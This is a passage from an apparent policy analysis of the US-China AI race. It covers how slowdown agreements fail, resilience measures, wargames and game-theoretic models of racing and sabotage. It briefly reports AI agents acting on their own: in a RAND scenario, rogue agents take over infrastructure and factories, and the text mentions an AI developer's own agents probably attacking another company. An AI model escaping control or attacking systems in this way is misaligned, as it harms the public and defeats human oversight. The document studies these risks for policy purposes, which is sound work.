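Delay alone only postpones the problem. As the agreement nears its end, the shift is again two years off, and the trailing government faces the same choice. The extra years help only if the two countries use them, for example to disperse their AI facilities, to work out how to check each other's training runs, or to learn whether a decisive lead is possible.

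Suspicion can make a slowdown worse than no agreement. Suppose Chinese leaders think that in an open race the United States has a 25 percent chance of a decisive win. In the earlier example the declining state attacked above 26 percent, so they would just hold back. A slowdown that both countries respected might cut the chance to 5 percent. But if American companies cheated while Chinese ones kept their promise, the chance might be 80 percent. With y as the chance that Chinese leaders assign to cheating, the overall chance of an American win is

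0.05 × (1 − y) + 0.80 × y = 0.05 + 0.75y

If y is 10 percent, the danger is 12.5 percent, half that of the open race. Once y reaches 27 percent, the agreement is more frightening than the race, and above 28 percent China attacks. In an open race, a government can at least respond to a rumour about its rival by speeding up its own work, but under an agreement its laboratories have made no progress in the meantime.

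American firms already keep their strongest models in-house for months, so Beijing would have reason to suspect them. Verification could limit that suspicion, but the best methods are not ready. A short slowdown with advance notice of large training runs would be easier to check than a long one, but it would give less time.

The leading country could slow down by itself for a few months and still be ahead, but the trailing country might not notice. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly, so American restraint might do little to change how Beijing sees the United States. If China then caught up, the United States might itself be tempted to attack.

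### What one government can do alone

| Measure | Can one government start it? | What it depends on late in the race |
|---|---|---|
| Resilient society and AI sites | Yes | Work already done |
| Nuclear forces that would survive an attack | Yes | Work already done |
| Declared restraint | Yes | The rival's trust |
| Published models and shared knowledge | Yes | Nothing, for what is already out |
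| Continuing access to chips or models | Yes, if the rival accepts it | The supplier's good faith |
| Agreed slowdown | No | Trust or verification on both sides |

Resilience does best on this test. Mueller points out that most protective measures are unconditional, meaning that a government carries them out in advance and a rival has to take them into account whether or not it believes the government's promises. Beijing could see that American AI ran at forty well-separated sites even if it disbelieved everything Washington said about its intentions. Most of these measures also add little to a government's power to attack. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues for making resilience and risk management core parts of a country's AI strategy, which suggests that a government could justify them even to officials who care only about competition.

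Rivals can still misunderstand resilience measures. According to the anonymous review of the Rideout strategy, Beijing could read the hardening of American data centres as preparation for a confrontation. That risk seems real for data centres but small for vaccine factories, backup power or better-protected hospitals, so a government worried about provoking its rival could start with those.

The larger obstacle in the United States is that private companies own most of what needs protecting. Mueller expects them to resist sacrificing efficiency for resilience unless they see the need, and a company racing its competitors has little reason to build a spare data centre or slow its researchers with security checks. The government could pay for some of this or require it by law. It would have to act while leaders still expected the race to last years, because dispersing an industry takes more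 than a few months.

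## Evidence from games and formal models of the race

Most of the measures described so far depend on assumptions about how governments will behave late in the race. No AI race has reached that point, so researchers study it with wargames and formal models. In a wargame, people play governments in an invented crisis while others record their decisions. A formal model derives a government's best choice from assumptions about its aims and beliefs, as the pre-emption and preventive-war models did above. CNAS observed in August 2026 that AGI's effect on competition between the United States and China had received less rigorous attention than the technology itself.

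### What a wargame can establish

Wargames are good at revealing problems that nobody had thought of, but bad at measuring how often something would happen. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains that to measure this, designers would have to build games like experiments, hold most things constant, run the games many times and test a stated hypothesis. Published games about an AI race are mostly exploratory.

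RAND played its Robot Insurgency scenario, described below, four times. If the players did something in all four runs, the true rate for groups like them could still be as low as 47 percent, at 95 percent confidence. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs of another scenario in the series, with 119 players. Anything that happened in all ten runs would have a true rate of at least 74 percent, at the same confidence level. But the players were not a random sample of the people who would advise Trump or Xi, so even a result seen in all ten runs is weak evidence about real leaders.

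Americans usually play China in these games. NSI's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) warns that its China team may have acted as Americans would in China's place, which analysts call mirror imaging. Players are also more comfortable than leaders would be in a real crisis. The Taiwan game described in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* took place in a Washington conference room, where a reporter played alongside staffers and China specialists.

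A game's designers also influence its results. Intelligence Rising, the best-known AI race game, is meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks as well as explore possible futures. Some of the AI Futures tabletop exercises start with an American government that is much more worried about AI than the real one and leads an international pause. This is a reasonable way to study how a pause might work, but not whether a government would agree to one.

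Researchers could run thousands of games cheaply with language models as players. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China over the Taiwan Strait, in which the American side had a new AI weapon. The models' simulated discussions had little real interaction between players, and the models could not account for players' backgrounds and personal preferences, so researchers still need to recruit people.

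### Races played to the end

In the game Intelligence Rising, typically four teams run governments, such as those of the United States and China, or large AI companies. Its developers drew on facilitators' experience of overseeing 43 games in four years. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the developers found that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". Companies told governments that safety mattered but often gave it less priority internally. The teams repeatedly made international agreements, which repeatedly came under strain.

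This supports the preventive-war model, because teams attacked when they expected to lose. But "sometimes" is only an impression of how often they attacked, and players may be more willing to attack near the end of a game because they don't have to live with the consequences.

In one such role-play, China had a large advantage in cyber capabilities and combined a cyberattack with a conventional attack on Alphabet's headquarters in California. Alphabet lost so many researchers that it had only one dice roll left to build AGI, and it failed. The American president retaliated with strategic nuclear weapons. China's attack worked partly because the rules tied success to the number of researchers and let an attack remove them. If the designers had spread Alphabet's staff across twenty cities, the China team might have seen no point in attacking.

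*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), which reports on a RAND exercise, also links aggression to the expectation of a lasting lead. The players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what each meant by AGI. The most aggressive options would have required the American government to bypass its usual procedures. An adviser who thinks of AGI as a sudden leap might therefore argue for skipping the discussions in which a colleague could question that definition.

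### Who attacked Los Angeles?

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs, starting in spring 2025, of a game about a misread event rather than a race. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 players acted as the president's most senior security advisers in a meeting. Of the 50 players, seven were current or former principals, the officials who would attend such a meeting in reality. Ten others were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts.

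The players first learned that a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and they heard reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, a week later, intelligence agencies confirmed that AI agents were acting on their own. The agents had spread worldwide and begun to take over factories, and they were not communicating with anyone.

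In the first turn, the players could not settle on a response without deciding whom to blame. If China was responsible, they considered the incident an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They thought it would be very hard to mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

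Players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would make them favour more aggressive responses. To see why, suppose that mobilising against China leads to a loss of 20 if China is guilty and 100 if an AI acted alone, and that the losses from cooperating with China are the reverse. Protecting infrastructure and waiting for evidence leads to a loss of 45 either way. Waiting is then best as long as the estimated chance that China did it is between 31 and 69 percent. If the advisers fear a second attack, the loss from waiting might be 65 instead. Waiting is then never the best choice, and they should mobilise as soon as they think China is more likely than not to be guilty.

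The players looked for actions that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots. These steps would make waiting less dangerous. The players also wanted ways to deter other countries from exploiting the crisis. Deterrence is riskier because Beijing could easily mistake American deployments after an accident for preparations to attack.

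In all four runs, players wanted a back channel to China on rogue AI, set up before a crisis so that officials on both sides would already know the problem. Trump and Xi agreed on a similar incident channel in 2026. One group noted that rogue agents would probably have compromised the world's telecommunications, so the players would need a separate, trusted way to communicate. An incident channel that runs over ordinary networks would be vulnerable in the same way.

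These results show what American advisers want when they are frightened, but not whether it would work. Nobody played China, so nobody could refuse the call, and the players never had to act on a report from Beijing that they doubted. The designers had also chosen to focus on loss of control over AI, so in the second turn they gave the players a certainty that real advisers might never get. The week's delay was realistic, though, since OpenAI took about that long in July 2026 to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

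### Crisis games with AI weapons

Two other groups of games test whether new technology makes leaders quicker to fight. In 2023, CSIS ran crisis games as a randomised trial with experienced players, described in *Algorithmic Stability*. CSIS varied the rival's level of AI and found no observable effect on the players' strategies. The trial concerned military AI, and players might react differently to a rival on the verge of AGI. Such a trial can also miss a modest effect.

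In "Hacking Nuclear Stability" (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, and two colleagues used a game with 580 players to study cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. They varied whether a team could hack the enemy's system or had a weakness in its own. Teams that feared for their own systems did not rush to use nuclear weapons. The greater danger came from teams whose overconfidence in their cyberweapons made them more willing to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. In the pre-emption model, such a team expects to lose little by striking first, so f is low.

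Vulnerable teams also tended to delegate or automate launch authority so that they could still retaliate if they lost contact. This is a reason to worry about the Lima pledge on human control, because governments may be most tempted to automate launches when they fear that AI could break into their command systems, even if they did not want to in calmer times.

In NSI's Taiwan game, signals of restraint may have encouraged an attack. The same China team faced two American security councils, one made up of people and the other played by an AI. The human council appeared willing to act aggressively, and China backed down. The AI council signalled that it wanted to avoid confrontation, and China attacked Kinmen and Matsu, islands that Taiwan holds near the Chinese coast, in preparation for an invasion. Each version was played only once, so the difference could be chance. But the result is a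 warning for advocates of reassurance, who assume that fear drives the rival. The China team wanted territory, and signs of American restraint made it easier to take.

### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one with less work on safety. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

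Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the value of the extra chance of being first. If A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, the left side is 0.2 × 60, or 12. The table gives one country's expected payoff for two values of c.

| Shared loss (c) | Neither accelerates | Only this country does | Only the rival does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
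| 5 | 70 | 77 | 53 | 65 |
| 20 | 70 | 62 | 38 | 50 |

When c is 5, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country accelerates, and both end up with 65 instead of 70. When c is 20, it becomes a coordination game, in which neither country wants to accelerate alone but each will do so if it expects the other to. Two countries that are equally worried about AI can therefore still race if they do not trust each other.

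In the model, a country does better by holding back if the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than 12/c. That threshold is 60 percent if c is 20 and 25 percent if c is 48. Measures that reveal a rival's pace can raise a country's confidence that the rival will hold back, but that won't help if c is below 12, because accelerating is then better even against a rival that is certain to hold back.

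Sharing the gains instead raises B. If the winner credibly promised the loser enough to raise B from 40 to 80, the extra chance of winning would be worth only 4, and a shared loss of 5 would be enough to make mutual restraint stable. If the loser instead expected to be dominated, so that B was −50, the extra chance would be worth 30, and the shared loss c would have to exceed 30.

Three assumptions matter most. First, the model assumes that both governments see the same risks. If one puts c at 20 and the other at 5, the second will accelerate regardless, and the first will follow once it realises this. Second, the shared loss is no larger when both countries accelerate than when one does, so joining a rival that is already racing adds no danger. If a second racer added more than 12 to the loss, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. Abraham and colleagues list this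 change as a possible extension of their model. Third, the model excludes attacks. War appears only as part of c, and a country that is falling behind cannot choose to bomb its rival's data centres.

### Racing over time

In a second version, the countries choose again in each round, and with probability p AGI does not arrive in that round. They can now punish cheating, for example by agreeing that if either accelerates, both will do so from then on. Countries that get the same returns from AI at either pace before AGI arrives can sustain restraint if

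c > (1 − p) × 12

A side that cheats gains an advantage for only one round before its rival responds. With c at 5, both sides race if they choose only once, but over repeated rounds restraint can hold as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any given round is below about 42 percent.

The length of a round depends on how long cheating goes unnoticed. If AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each month, a country that takes three months to catch cheating faces a 14 percent chance that AGI arrives before it can respond, and restraint can hold. If detection takes a year, the chance is 46 percent, and restraint fails. This is the clearest support in either RAND model for advance notice of training runs and other quick forms of monitoring, even imprecise ones.

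The chance of AGI per month should rise as the technology gets closer, but Abraham and colleagues keep it constant. If both governments knew the month in which cheating would become worthwhile, neither would have a reason to hold back in the month before, because the deal was about to collapse anyway, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier month. Uncertainty about that date could protect an agreement, though uncertainty makes governments nervous in other parts of the race.

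### When sabotage is an option

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models hostile acts directly. In its single-round version, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and decisive new weapons from AGI breakthroughs, each of which makes the competition worse.

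An example with different numbers shows why sabotage can be the better choice whatever the rival does. Suppose each economy would grow by 10 if left alone, and sabotage reduces the victim's growth by 6 and the attacker's by 1. A government that cares only about its own growth never sabotages. Now suppose it also subtracts half of its rival's growth from its own payoff, because a richer rival is more dangerous. Its payoff is 5 if both governments show restraint and 7 if it sabotages a peaceful rival. If the rival attacks, its payoff is −0.5 with restraint and 1.5 with sabotage. Both governments therefore attack, and each ends up with 1.5 instead of 5.

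The result depends on how much a government dislikes its rival's gains. In this example, a government gains from sabotage if it would give up more than a sixth of a point of its own growth to prevent a point of its rival's. Bessent's and Trump's talk of staying ahead suggests that American leaders would easily meet that condition. But the example leaves out retaliation, which a one-round game cannot include, and the risk that sabotage would start a war. If the expected loss from war were more than 2, the government would not sabotage a peaceful rival.

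Root finds that cooperation could become possible once the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misaligned systems and the spread of dangerous AI. A larger c has a similar effect in the other RAND study. Neither study shows that leaders would see the risks as large enough, and in both models leaders who dismiss the dangers of AI have no reason to hold back.

Abraham and colleagues find that repetition makes restraint easier, but Root finds that it worsens competition. One likely explanation is that countries start each round evenly matched in the first model, so they can punish cheating at any time. If the stronger side's advantage grows from round to round, its rival may soon be too weak to punish cheating.

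Dustin Tingley tested this second situation in "The Dark Side of the Future" (2011). Players in a laboratory repeatedly divided money while their relative strength shifted. They wasted more money on conflict when the game was more likely to continue, because the weakening side had more to lose later. Repetition can thus push a declining rival to attack, as a higher δ does in the preventive-war model, even though it helps equal rivals cooperate.

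### Public support for a preventive strike

Surveys about nuclear programmes give a rough idea of how people might view an attack on a rival's AI projects. In "Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace" (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks described a country that was developing nuclear weapons and asked 762 British and 1,273 American adults whether their country should bomb its nuclear sites. British support was 34 percent if the country was not a democracy and 21 percent if it was, and the gap among Americans was about 11 points. People were less willing to attack a democracy mainly because they found it less threatening and thought an attack less moral, not because they expected a harder fight.

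China is not a democracy, so American voters might be fairly receptive to an attack on its AI projects. But the survey described a country that did not yet have nuclear weapons, and support would presumably be lower for an attack on a nuclear power. A data centre would probably also seem less frightening than a bomb factory, at least until an AI disaster changed people's minds.

Governments also seem to care who the rival is. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) studied cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked or considered attacking nuclear facilities. States were more likely to do so if they had already fought the other country, if it was highly autocratic, or if its foreign policy interests differed sharply from theirs. This suggests that two pairs of rivals with the same gap in AI could face very different risks of war. Neither RAND model can capture this difference, because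 both omit the history between the rivals.

### Where the evidence agrees

The most consistent finding is that governments become more aggressive when they expect a lasting loss. It appears in Intelligence Rising, Two Moonshots, Tingley's experiment and the preventive-war model. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because modellers and game designers have read the same theories. CSIS's null result suggests that facing a better-equipped rival is not enough to make players attack if they don't think the difference will decide their future.

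The evidence on uncertainty is more mixed. Uncertainty made the Robot Insurgency players more aggressive, but Schneider's players were more dangerous when they were confident that their cyberweapons would work. These findings are compatible because uncertainty about who attacked leads people to assume the worst, whereas uncertainty about whether their own attack will succeed makes them hesitate. This fits Mueller's warning about openness, which should help more when it reveals intentions than when it reveals a target's weak points.

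Few of these studies tested a measure by giving it to some groups and withholding it from others.

| Measure | Evidence from simulation | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Players in all four runs of Robot Insurgency wanted one; students cooperate better when they can talk | A team that can ignore or disbelieve the call |
| Human control over nuclear use | Vulnerable teams in Schneider's games leaned towards automation | A pledge already in force |
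| Openness | Quick detection sustains restraint in the repeated model | Players who can hide work |
| Threat of sabotage | Dominates Root's single-round game; mostly slowed projects in Abecassis's exercises | Agreed red lines and warnings |
| Non-attack pledge | None in these studies | A pledge that teams can break |
| Resilience | Robot Insurgency players asked for backup systems | Teams that already have them |
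| Shared gains | Make restraint stable in Abraham and colleagues' model if the loser gets enough | A winner that can break its promise |
| Agreed slowdown | Intelligence Rising teams reached agreements, which came under strain | Cheating that the other side must detect |

Smith and colleagues suggested that later runs of Robot Insurgency could give players a way to trace the attack quickly, or better-protected infrastructure. Those runs would be a step towards a real test, but a real test would take many games. Suppose that trailing teams attack in 60 percent of games without an incident channel and in 30 percent with one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 42 games of each kind, or roughly a thousand players in groups of twelve. Schneider and her colleagues recruited 580 players, so a study of this size is feasible.
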